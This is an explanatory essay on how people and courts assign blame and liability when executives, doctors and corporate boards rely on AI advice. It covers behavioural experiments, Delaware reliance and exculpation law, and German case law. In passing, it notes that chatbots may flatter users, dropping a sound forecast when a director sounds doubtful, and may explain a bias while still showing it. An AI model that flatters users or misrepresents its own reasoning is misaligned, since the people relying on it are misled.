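Most executives who consult AI still make the decision themselves, so an experiment on advice is closer to their situation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked 633 Americans to judge people who had either kept 100 points or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity. Some of these people had first read advice from GPT-4 or another person. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three points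 from the person they were judging.

The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, 4.34 punishing those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 punishing those who had ignored advice to share. Whether the selfish advice came from AI or a person made almost no difference (4.33 points for AI, 4.35 for a person). Yet the judges rated people as more responsible when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice. People's opinions about responsibility evidently don't always match how much they punish, so there is reason to be cautious about studies that only measure opinions.

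If boards react similarly, bad AI advice would protect an executive slightly, but ignoring good advice would leave her worse off than if she had not asked for any.

### Doctors before mock juries

Jurors can make those they blame pay damages. Researchers have mostly studied how jurors would judge doctors, because AI is already common in medicine and patients sue.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's treatment advice and harms the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the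 judge appoints. In the story, a cancer patient gets either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

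Participants rated the doctor 0.42 points more favorably when the AI supported the dose he gave, whichever dose it was. The German physicians were also more lenient about the non-standard dose when the AI had recommended it, but the other Germans rated it about the same whether or not the AI had recommended it. Every version of the story included an AI system, so the figures can't show whether its agreement helped the doctor or its disagreement hurt him.

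Another experiment did include a case without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In a case about a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist more than agreeing with it helped. Jurors were more lenient if they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both had missed the bleed and jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears were mistaken, only a third sided with the patient.

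When a doctor reads the scan can also affect how much he is blamed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors by some of the same researchers. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a bleed that the radiologist did not see. Nearly 75% of jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% if he had also read it beforehand. An executive might likewise be blamed less if she wrote down her own view before consulting an AI system, although nobody seems to have tested this.

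Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that such reactions give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI even when they think it is wrong. Patients would then face needless tests and worry. Similarly, a chief executive who approves a doubtful AI recommendation because rejecting it would look worse later puts shareholders' money at risk.

The comparison with medicine is limited because jurors can judge a doctor against a standard treatment but have no similar standard for whether a company should buy its rival. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most shareholder suits against directors in Delaware, also has no juries. The experiments are more relevant when an injured outsider sues before a jury.

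### The moral crumple zone

The researcher M. C. Elish, who studied accountability in automated aviation, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the system and the people who built or chose it. For example, a bank clerk might have to approve 300 loan recommendations a day. If the model turns out to have discriminated, every refusal has the clerk's name on it, rather than that of the executive who bought the model and set the pace.

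This predicts that junior staff like the clerk would get more blame because of the machine, not less, and that any relief would go to the people above them.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found support for the first half of that prediction. In four studies, 1,801 people in all considered a case in which a bank employee and a teammate had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The teammate was either another person or an AI system, and the story did not show which of the two had caused the problem. Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, although blaming the machine would have been more comfortable. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which seems to be why they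 saw the employee as the one who could have acted differently. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the person in the story had moderate agency, participants gave him an average blame rating of 93.8 and the AI 25.3. When he had little agency, the AI's rating rose to 57.2, but his fell only to 86.5.

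But Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, found that people held the human reviewer much less responsible when the AI had done more of the work. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly. On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 when the AI had only searched documents and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. In the latter case, participants held the AI more responsible than the reviewer.

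The results conflict partly because the studies had different designs. Nyilasy and colleagues changed the employee's teammate but kept the job the same, while Liu and Li changed the job, so that in the last version the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. It is reasonable to blame people less when they had less to do, and both results could be right if a person gets some relief from a smaller role but less from an AI colleague than from a human one. The difference in designs doesn't explain why the person with little agency still got most of the blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Liu and Li's study also deserves less weight because its records are poor and don't show why 18 potential participants dropped out of the sample.

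Survey answers about who is responsible when AI-assisted decisions cause harm depend on who is asked. In medicine, the public mostly holds doctors responsible, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions, according to a summary in *From Assistance to Autonomy*. Business surveys also conflict. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* that respondents in different studies variously named the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board and others.

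These experiments mostly concern the person who works most directly with the AI. None of them tests an arrangement many companies use, in which an employee checks an AI system's work under a chief executive. The Zurich results suggest that much of the blame would shift from the executive to that employee. If so, a rule that a human must approve every AI decision could protect the executive who wrote it from blame better than the AI does.

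### AI compared with the consultant

Companies can already pay outsiders to take blame. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that this is one reason for hiring management consultants, whose advice often leads to unpopular decisions. They also quote the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. It advertised that such an executive could make the painful decisions and leave, so that the permanent leader would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

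Leib and colleagues' results suggest that AI advice could help leaders share responsibility about as well as human advice does, since people punished those who followed either kind equally. But managers may not expect this. In a 2023 study cited by Leib and colleagues, experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that relying on AI provokes stronger regret than relying on a person's advice. A consultant, unlike a chatbot, can attend the board meeting, defend the plan and lose the client if it fails.

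Hiring someone else to take the blame also offers only limited protection. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce an unfair decision that someone else had made, and the people it hurt punished both of them. A consulting firm probably gives less protection if everyone can see that it was hired to announce a decision the chief executive had already made.

When leaders keep asking for advice until they get the answer they want, it is harder for others to see if the adviser is an AI. A consultant would notice if a client asked for a fifth version of the same report, and might talk about it. A chief executive can question a chatbot in private until it produces the answer she wants, and show the board only that answer. The risk for her is that the conversation leaves a record, as Köbis and colleagues note about delegation to machines in general.

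In the experiments, the judges always knew what the adviser had recommended. Shareholders usually don't, and they are most likely to hear about AI advice when the chief executive thinks disclosing it will help her or when a court requires her to. They also have much more at stake than a student who gives up one point to punish a stranger. Dismissing a chief executive may mean a large severance payment, months of uncertainty and a successor who could be worse, so shareholders may keep someone they do blame. The experiments can show how an excuse changes people's first reaction, but not whether that reaction would lead to a chief executive's dismissal.

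## How courts review a failed decision that rested on AI advice

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether directors or officers breached their duties to a company by relying on AI advice. The Krafton judgment comes closest, but it concerned a contract dispute, according to Potomac Law's *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (2026). Predictions therefore have to start from cases about human advisers. In Delaware, a shareholder who sues over a failed decision has to meet a series of legal requirements before any director pays, and most of them have little to do with the quality of the advice.

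An invented acquisition shows how they work. A listed maker of kitchen appliances has nine directors, including its chief executive. The finance chief, who is not a director, gives an AI system the accounts of a company that makes smart thermostats and asks it to forecast sales. The system predicts growth of 30% a year. She puts the forecast on a slide, the chief executive recommends the purchase, and the board approves a price of $900 million after an hour's discussion. The forecast assumes that the thermostat company's two largest customers will renew their contracts. Neither customer renews, and the company is bankrupt within eighteen months. None of the directors had a stake in it. A shareholder of the appliance maker brings a derivative suit against the directors and the finance chief.

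### The demand requirement

Because the claim belongs to the company, its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board to sue (a "demand") or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the claim fairly. Many shareholders argue futility because the board can refuse a demand.

The current test comes from a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court case, *United Food v. Zuckerberg*. The court asks whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who benefited or who faces such liability. If at least half of the directors meet any of these conditions, the shareholder can go ahead without a demand. At the appliance maker, she would need five of the nine directors to meet one.

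She has to make this case in her complaint, with specific facts about each director, before she can question anyone under oath. The company can meanwhile ask the court to dismiss the suit.

In March 2025, after news reports that large companies were thinking of leaving the state, Delaware amended its company law through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), making it harder for shareholders to show that a director has a conflict of interest. Under the new section 144(d)(2), courts presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 against a constitutional challenge in February 2026.

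Will, the judge in the Krafton case, wrote the first ruling to apply the presumption, *Ayers v. Foley*, which the Delaware Courts published on 15 June 2026. A shareholder of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial objected to a $50 million share grant to its founder and chairman, William Foley. The company had eleven directors. The shareholder conceded that five were independent, and Foley had an interest in his own grant, so the shareholder had to successfully challenge the independence of all of the other five.

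He pointed to their seats on the boards of Foley's other companies, the fees they earned there, business dealings, and joint investments in sports teams such as the Vegas Golden Knights. Will found that this was not enough for three of the five, and she did not need to consider the other two. *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Horvath, Siegel and Wang, 2026) explains that she read "substantial" as a test of how serious a tie is, so a long list of minor ties does not pass it. Although the presumption appears in a section about conflicted transactions, she also applied it to the demand test.

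SB 21 therefore helps the appliance maker's directors on benefit and independence, and their use of AI doesn't hurt them on either question. Even a director who owned shares in the AI vendor would not have had an interest in the thermostat company, although she might have been less willing to hear criticism of the forecast. The shareholder's remaining argument is that at least five directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. To assess it, the court has to look ahead to the rest of the case.

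### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that the directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. It leaves their decision alone unless the shareholder shows that they had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the shareholder shows this, the directors generally have to prove that both the price and their dealings were entirely fair, a much more demanding standard, according to Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2010).

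This test covers how the board made its decision, not whether the forecast was accurate. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2000), Chief Justice Veasey wrote that due care in making decisions is "process due care only". Courts do not review whether the decision was reasonable, and they intervene on its substance only if it was irrational or if the company gave away its assets for so little that no sensible businessperson could have thought the exchange worthwhile. The $900 million the board paid for the thermostat company was probably too much, but it was not a gift, because the company had real products and customers at the time.

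One of several reasons for this leniency is that directors of public companies usually own few of the shares, so they receive little of the gain from a successful risk but could be liable for an entire loss. This reasoning comes from *Gagliardi v. TriFoods*, a 1996 opinion that Uebler quotes.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning the company $500 million and a 40% chance of losing it $300 million. The expected gain is $180 million, so shareholders with diversified investments should want the company to go ahead. A director who owns 0.1% of the shares can expect to gain $180,000. If courts made directors repay the loss in one of every twenty failures, the board's expected liability would be 0.4 × 0.05 × $300 million, or $6 million. Each of nine directors would then expect to pay about $667,000, so a director thinking of her own money would vote against the project.

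This reasoning applies whether the sales forecast came from a banker or a chatbot. It protects directors from the consequences of taking risks, but they still have to find out what the risks are.

Courts also judge directors by a lower standard than the one they tell directors to meet. Open Casebook contrasts the "standard of conduct", which describes how directors should behave, with the more forgiving "standard of review", which decides whether they lose in court. Veasey similarly distinguished ideal governance from legal liability. He wrote that shareholders who dislike a board's sloppy habits can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but a court will not intervene for that reason alone. A board could therefore use AI in a way that governance advisers would criticise and still win the case.

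### Gross negligence and the sale of Trans Union

The best-known example of gross negligence by a board is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints at length. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, a listed company that mainly leased railcars, was approaching retirement and decided to look for a buyer. He asked the company's controller whether a buyer could pay $55 a share, mostly with borrowed money, and repay the debt with Trans Union's own cash. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom then proposed the $55 price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed but wanted an answer within three days.

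Van Gorkom gave the directors a day's notice of a board meeting at noon on Saturday 20 September, and did not tell most of them what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it, and the directors had no written summary or valuation. The finance chief, Donald Romans, said $55 was within the fair range, but at the low end. His department had only estimated what a buyer could afford to borrow, and nobody asked him to explain further. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

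The directors won at trial. They pointed to the large premium over the market price, the chance that another buyer might offer more, and their own experience. Four were chief executives of other companies, and one was a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. In January 1985 a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision and held the directors grossly negligent. The court found that a few questions would have revealed that the $55 price was based on what a buyer could finance, and that nobody had worked out what the company was worth. It didn't require an outside valuation, or even a written one.

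A board that adopts a chatbot's answer can make the same mistake. The appliance maker's directors wanted a forecast of the thermostat company's sales after the acquisition, but the forecast they got from the AI system assumed that the company's biggest customers would stay. A director who asked about the forecast's assumptions would probably have found this out, just as a director who questioned Romans would have learned that he had not valued Trans Union.

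AI output may also make the problem harder to see than it was with Romans, whose hesitant remarks at least suggested that more work was necessary. A chatbot can produce a twenty-page report with tables and a section on risks in a few minutes, and the board's file will look much fuller than Trans Union's. A court that examines process would still have to ask whether the directors read the report and understood where its figures came from.

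Speed is only one factor. If directors receive an AI forecast a week early, have the finance staff test it and spend the meeting questioning its assumptions, they have done far more than Trans Union's board, even if the forecast proves wildly wrong. If they first see a chatbot's answer on a screen and approve a $900 million purchase twenty minutes later, they have done about as little as Trans Union's board. The appliance maker's board falls between these two. Its finance chief attended and had prepared a slide, but the board spent only an hour on the largest purchase in the company's history.

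The shareholder shouldn't rely heavily on the comparison with *Van Gorkom*. According to Open Casebook, it is the only case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for breaching the duty of care, and the casebook's editor doubts that a court would do so on the same facts today. The plaintiffs also had an easier start because they sued as a class over the price of their own shares, so they did not have to persuade a court to let them bring the company's claim.

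### The reliance defence

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, so under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. Reliance on an outside adviser is protected only if the adviser is a "person", the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence", and the corporation or someone acting for it chose the adviser "with reasonable care".

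Reliance can protect directors even after a court has found that they were careless. In a case Uebler describes, the Delaware Supreme Court held that Technicolor's directors had breached their duty of care when they sold the company for $23 a share. When the case went back to the Court of Chancery, it recognised for the first time that reliance under section 141(e) could still be a defence to liability.

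#### A chatbot's answer

Suppose the appliance maker's directors had asked a chatbot for the forecast themselves and used its answer directly. Their first difficulty would be that Section 141 requires an adviser to be a "person". This is broader than "natural person", the term the section uses for directors, and leaves room for firms such as investment banks. But an AI system is neither a human being nor a firm. A July 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq concludes that it is not a person for this purpose, and that directors have to rely on the people who use the system and check its output.

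The directors might argue that the vendor is a person because it is a company. This argument is weaker if the vendor only sold them access to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody there knew about the thermostat company or presented any opinion on it. It is stronger if the vendor's own analysts prepared the forecast and stood behind it, but then the board has hired an ordinary consultant who uses AI. Calling the answer one of the company's "records" because someone saved it on a server wouldn't help much either, since directors could then avoid all the conditions on outside advisers by saving the advice.

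California's law may leave more room to argue that directors can rely on AI advice. Section 309(b) of its Corporations Code lets directors rely on officers and employees they consider reliable and competent, on board committees, and on lawyers, accountants and "other persons" in matters that the director believes are within their expertise. A post on JD Supra notes that the code defines "person" loosely enough for someone to claim that an AI system qualifies. The post supports this partly with a line about the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so it may be partly a joke. Even if a court accepted the argument, a California director would still have to act in good faith and make reasonable inquiries when the circumstances called for them.

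Directors would probably find it easier to show that an AI is competent than that it is a person. If a model had forecast the sales of fifty similar companies well, directors would have a reason to trust its next forecast, perhaps a better reason than many human advisers could offer. A general chatbot's reputation for cleverness would be much weaker evidence, especially if nobody had tested the chatbot on this kind of task.

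Careful selection would require the directors to know which system produced the forecast and whether anyone had checked that version. This is less often a problem with human experts. The company might test a system thoroughly in January and find in June that the vendor has replaced the underlying model, or an executive might use a personal account on a system the company never chose.

Good faith concerns the directors' honesty. Directors who believed the forecast and had no reason to doubt it would meet this test, but directors who knew that someone had rewritten the prompt until the answer supported the purchase would not. The law firm Goodwin (2026) adds that directors who use AI to inform themselves must be reasonably informed about the AI. This is sensible advice, but no court has adopted it as a rule.

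The word "person" alone would probably disqualify a chatbot's answer under section 141(e). The directors would not automatically lose the case without this defence, because the shareholder would still have to show gross negligence. The directors could also still argue that consulting a good system was part of a careful process.

#### An employee's report

The directors may get more protection if they rely on the 30% forecast from the finance chief's slide than if they rely on the same forecast from the chatbot's screen. She is an officer of the company, so the statute covers information she presents to the board. The conditions about expert competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders.

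How much more depends on what she did with the forecast. The directors relied on her judgment, with AI as one of her tools, if she compared the forecast with the target's order book, changed the doubtful figures and could defend the result. If she copied the number without checking it, they relied on her in name only. The *Van Gorkom* court allowed directors to rely on their chairman's opinion of a price only if he had reached it "on a sound basis". It also required "good faith, not blind, reliance" on any report.

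The hardest case is when the slide doesn't mention AI. If the directors see a plausible forecast from a finance chief they trust and have no particular reason to question it, they would probably keep their protection, even if a model generated every figure. If the slide had disclosed the AI's role, a court might have expected more questions. The law therefore gives directors a mild incentive not to ask whether AI was used, although not asking would be risky if the figures looked odd or the purchase was as important as this one.

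#### How shareholders can defeat the defence

*Brehm v. Eisner* shows how hard it is for shareholders to overcome a board's defense that it relied on a human expert. Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and let him go little more than a year later. Shareholders valued his severance at more than $140 million, including about $39 million in cash. Graef Crystal, the pay expert who had advised the board on the contract, later admitted that nobody had calculated what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz early.

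Veasey accepted that the figure was important and that Crystal or the board could have worked it out. He also called the boards' procedures "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory", going by the shareholders' account. But the court presumed that the directors had relied properly on Crystal, and his later regrets did not rebut that. To continue, the shareholders needed specific facts. Veasey gave six examples of what they could try to show:

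| What the shareholders could show | How it might arise with an AI forecast |
|---|---|
| The directors did not actually rely on the expert | The board had already settled on the purchase and ordered a forecast for the file |
| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that an executive had discarded four unfavourable forecasts |
| They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence | They asked a general chatbot to value an untested drug |
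| Nobody selected the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame | The directors chose the system themselves and ignored its failure in a trial |
| The directors ignored something so obvious, important and easy to find that they were grossly negligent whatever the expert advised | Two customers provided most of the target's revenue, and no director asked about their contracts |
| The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | The board paid $900 million for a company it knew to be worthless |

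The appliance shareholder's best argument is that the board didn't ask about the target's biggest customers. A director should know to ask that without any advice, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system can be an expert. The shareholder would still need facts that bring the omission close to gross negligence, such as a warning about the contracts in papers the board had received.

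The court let the Disney shareholders rewrite their complaint, and the second version went to trial. The trial took 37 days between October 2004 and January 2005. The directors won, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006.

The defence also has limits unrelated to AI. The Court of Chancery has confined it to the duty of care, so a director with a personal interest in the target could not use it. Uebler considers this unfair to interested directors who honestly follow expert advice, since the statute doesn't contain this restriction. Section 141(e) also protects only directors and members of board committees. The chief executive can use it for his vote as a director, but the finance chief, who consulted the AI, has no seat on the board. The statute doesn't promise her full protection, though she can argue that her checks were careful enough.

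### Exculpation

Even if the shareholder could prove gross negligence and defeat the reliance defence, the directors would probably owe nothing. Insurance premiums for directors rose sharply after *Van Gorkom*, and the year after the ruling Delaware passed section 102(b)(7), which allows exculpation clauses in company charters. Open Casebook describes such clauses as standard.

The clause cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. It also removes only liability for damages, so a court could still block a careless purchase before it closed, though this does not help shareholders who first learn of the AI forecast after the target has collapsed.

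Exculpation also matters at the start of a case. A director who was merely careless, and whose company's charter contains an exculpation clause, does not face a substantial likelihood of having to pay. The court therefore treats her as able to consider a demand fairly, and the shareholder's case fails at this stage. In *Ayers*, Will considered this point as an alternative ground. Even if the approval process had been defective, the shareholder would have needed specific facts suggesting bad faith, and he had none.

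Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that the committees' reliance on independent pay and legal advisers weighed strongly against any such suggestion. One committee had asked for a report on the pay consultant's independence, reviewed it at a second meeting and requested a legal memorandum. A board that relies on AI could seek similar reassurance by testing the system and asking a person with no stake in the deal to review its answer. A chatbot's own statement that it is impartial would provide much less reassurance.

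Most claims over AI-assisted decisions would probably fail at the demand requirement, largely because of exculpation. The use of AI makes almost no difference to that result. If the appliance maker had paid a bank for the same forecast, the shareholder would still have had to discredit the same five directors, and the charter would have excused the same carelessness. The court may never consider her arguments about the word "person".

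AI could matter more if its use produced evidence of dishonesty. Suppose the chief executive had run the forecast eleven times, found that the purchase lost money in ten of them and shown the board only the favourable one. A human analyst could have run the same forecasts for him, but the AI system might have saved every version. Deliberately misleading the board would be a breach of loyalty, and exculpation would not protect the chief executive. The other directors would probably keep their protection, because they honestly relied on what he told them.

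Officers have less protection than directors. Since August 2022, a Delaware company's charter has been able to protect certain senior officers, including the chief executive and the finance chief, from damages for breaching the duty of care. This protection covers only claims that shareholders bring for themselves, such as a suit by the thermostat company's former shareholders claiming that its officers carelessly sold it for too little. It does not cover claims by the company or derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The appliance maker's finance chief could therefore be liable for damages if her use of the forecast was grossly negligent, while the directors who approved the purchase would owe nothing for the same carelessness.

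In practice, the demand requirement shields her too. If the directors are independent of her and face no serious risk of liability themselves, they decide whether the company sues her. They may prefer not to, since her lawyers would ask in open court why nine directors approved the purchase in an hour. Her position would be much worse if the $900 million loss bankrupted the appliance maker as well, because a bankruptcy trustee could bring the company's claims without making a demand, and the charter would still protect the directors but not her.

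## Whether relying on AI should change the deference courts give

A Delaware court would probably treat the appliance maker's purchase much as if a bank had supplied the forecast. Legal scholars disagree about whether it should. Judges developed the business judgment rule when directors' advisers were people, whom directors could question. If judges deferred to directors partly for that reason, the case for deference may be weaker when the adviser is an AI model.

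### AI as one more tool

One view is that courts need not change the deference they give boards that rely on AI. Langenbucher (2024) sets this view out clearly in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* but doesn't hold it. Boards have long used calculators, spreadsheets and statistical software, and courts have assumed without much discussion that the decision remained the board's own. Directors only have to make sure that the tool meets the market standard and that someone uses it properly. On this view, an AI system that predicts how investors will receive a share offering does the same job as the regression the finance department used to run.

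The comparison with a calculator is flawed because a calculator only does the sum it is given, while an AI system can propose a strategy, compare it with the alternatives and recommend one. Directors who blindly follow its recommendation have still formally made the decision, and someone who sees AI as a mere tool might be satisfied with that.

Defenders of existing law can reply that courts already know how to deal with blind reliance. As in the Trans Union case, a judge can ask what directors read and what they questioned, and needs no theory of AI to do so. This works well against careless boards, but it helps less when a careful board asks good questions and gets answers it cannot assess.

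### An adviser that directors cannot question

Langenbucher's concern is that second board. She argues that both Delaware and German law rest on the assumption that directors and experts can have a meaningful dialogue, even if they trained in different fields. A director can ask a human expert why a factor matters and compare the explanation with her own experience.

Langenbucher's example is a board considering a stock exchange listing. An AI system might find that the chief executive's looks, or the number of coffee shops near the exchange, help predict how well a listing will go. A director would want to know why, but the system has only found a correlation, which may disappear when circumstances change. If the model is a "black box", whose workings its users cannot inspect, she will not learn which factors mattered. A model that lists its factors and their weights is better, but the list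 won't help if the mistake is somewhere else, such as in the data.

This argument is now partly out of date, because directors can ask a language model what it assumed, object to an assumption and get a new forecast in seconds, which few human experts could manage. Langenbucher anticipated part of this and wrote that such an exchange only looks like a conversation. The research on share prices gives her some support, because it found that language models can explain a bias correctly and still show it. A model's account of its reasons may therefore not describe how it reached the forecast. A chatbot that tends to agree may also drop a sound forecast because a director sounded doubtful. Questioning a model works well for finding its assumptions, but its answers are poor evidence of whether the forecast is right.

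Some German scholars think that a board which relies on an opaque AI model has abdicated, meaning that it has given away authority it must exercise itself. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, does not want to ban such models and replies that few directors understand how a search engine works either. She describes a drug company whose board is deciding whether to invest in research based on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. The directors can use AlphaFold's results without knowing how it reached them, but they need to know how reliable the results are, what it would cost to check them and how much the company could gain or lose. The risk that remains is an ordinary business risk.

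To decide how closely a court should look, she uses two scales. She calls the first "trust", which is the amount of discretion the law gives the board on that subject. The second is "ownership", or how far the decision is the directors' own work and not something they took from others. Together they produce four combinations:

| | The directors largely made the decision themselves | The directors relied heavily on AI or other help |
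|---|---|---|
| **Business judgment, with wide discretion** | Least scrutiny, as when AlphaFold's results prompt a research investment | More scrutiny |
| **Compliance with the law, with little discretion** | More scrutiny | Most scrutiny, as when a black-box model approves or refuses loans |

Buying the thermostat company was a business judgment, so it belongs in the top row. It goes in the right column because the board took its growth forecast from an AI system and discussed it for an hour. If the forecast had only drawn the directors' attention to the company, and they had then studied its customers and contracts themselves, the decision would go in the left column.

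Suppose the directors had also relied on AI output stating that the merger didn't need a competition authority's approval. That part of the decision belongs in the bottom row, because directors may not weigh a deal's profit against the chance that it breaks the law. A court could therefore examine one part of the decision much more closely than another.

On these scales, a board that trusts its instincts and asks nobody scores high on ownership, so it might, awkwardly, face less scrutiny than a board that sought help. Langenbucher responds that directors who painstakingly check the information they receive own the decision fully, wherever the information came from. That is sensible, but the scrutiny a board faces would then depend on what counts as checking, and she leaves the details of directors' duties to later research.

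### The German plausibility check

German courts have already developed a test for checking expert advice. In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice adopted a business judgment rule similar to Delaware's, and Parliament later wrote it into section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act. Under that rule, according to Fleischer's *Liability of Managing Directors under German Stock Corporation Law*, directors do not breach their duty if they had good reason to think they were acting on adequate information and for the company's benefit.

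Directors of German companies are liable even for slight negligence, and they must prove that they were careful. A separate supervisory board must normally sue them if it finds that the company has a good claim. Fleischer notes that supervisory boards are still reluctant to do this, partly because a lawsuit might expose their own failure to supervise.

Managers can still make an expensive mistake without having to pay for it. In 2000 Deutsche Telekom spent more than €8 billion on a mobile phone licence that turned out to be a bad investment. The Federal Court of Justice found no breach because the managers had prepared the decision well and the technology looked promising. It also pointed out that all the company's competitors had joined the auction and outside banks were willing to lend. Such agreement would be weaker evidence of a sound decision if the competitors and the banks had all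 consulted the same AI model.

The court set out its test for expert advice most fully in the ISION case (II ZR 234/09), decided in September 2011. A management board had increased its company's capital by a method that the courts later found illegal. A supervisory board member had suggested the method, and his own law firm had worked on it. The managers said they had relied on the firm in good faith, but the court did not accept this.

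Strohn (2012), in *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, writes that the managers should have given the adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and the necessary documents. The adviser had to be independent and qualified to answer that particular question, and the managers had to check carefully whether the answer was plausible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) adds that the opinion must be in writing. Managers who do all this are not liable even if the advice was wrong. In an earlier case, the court dismissed the claim against a manager who had relied on an auditor's mistaken conclusion that a company was not insolvent.

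The plausibility check is meant to stop managers from using an opinion written to please them as a "fig leaf". Strohn admits that it is difficult to say exactly what the check involves. An opinion fails if it contradicts itself, overlooks the leading judgments or is visibly superficial. The manager has to read it thoroughly and ask whether she, as a layperson, understands it and finds it convincing. She should also record her reasons.

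ISION was about legal advice, so applying it to a sales forecast would extend it, but most of it still applies to the thermostat purchase. The finance chief gave the AI system only the target's accounts, not the customer contracts, so the forecast could not reflect that the two largest customers were free to leave. A court might reject the reliance defence for that reason alone.

A requirement of independence would rule out asking a chatbot to check its own forecast, just as the firm that designed the capital increase could not approve it. The finance department could check the forecast if it had not prepared it. According to Mondaq, a regional court in Munich has held that a company's legal department is generally suitable for the equivalent task. Strohn warns, however, that employees may not be independent if managers have already settled on a plan and only want support for it. A chatbot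 that tends to agree with its user has the same weakness. The best evidence of qualifications would again be a record of good forecasts for similar companies.

The plausibility check can be simple. Suppose the thermostat company has sales of $200 million, $120 million of it from its two largest customers. If sales grow by 30%, they will reach $260 million after a year. If both customers leave and sales to everyone else still grow by 30%, they will fall to $104 million. Any director can do this calculation without knowing how the model works, and it shows that the purchase depends mainly on two contracts.

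She could also compare the 30% with the company's past growth, ask what the system would have predicted two years earlier, and see whether a small change in the question produces a very different number. A board checklist in Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) already covers whether directors have critically reviewed the underlying assumptions and documented the process.

German judges may also look into how a company produced a forecast. In *II ZR 146/09* (2011), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered a board member of an auditing firm who had expanded one of its branches. It held that a court must normally hear an expert on whether he had started from a properly prepared earnings forecast, unless the judges can show that they have the expertise. An expert examining an AI forecast would want the prompts, the data and the model. The vendor may have withdrawn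 the model by the time of a trial, but the directors still have to prove that they were careful.

### Informing judgment or replacing it

A board could carry out each of these checks and still approve whatever the system recommends. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) addresses this kind of board, arguing that courts tolerate directors' mistakes because the directors made the decisions themselves. If an opaque system in effect made the decision, a court has no human judgment to respect. Deference therefore remains defensible only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment".

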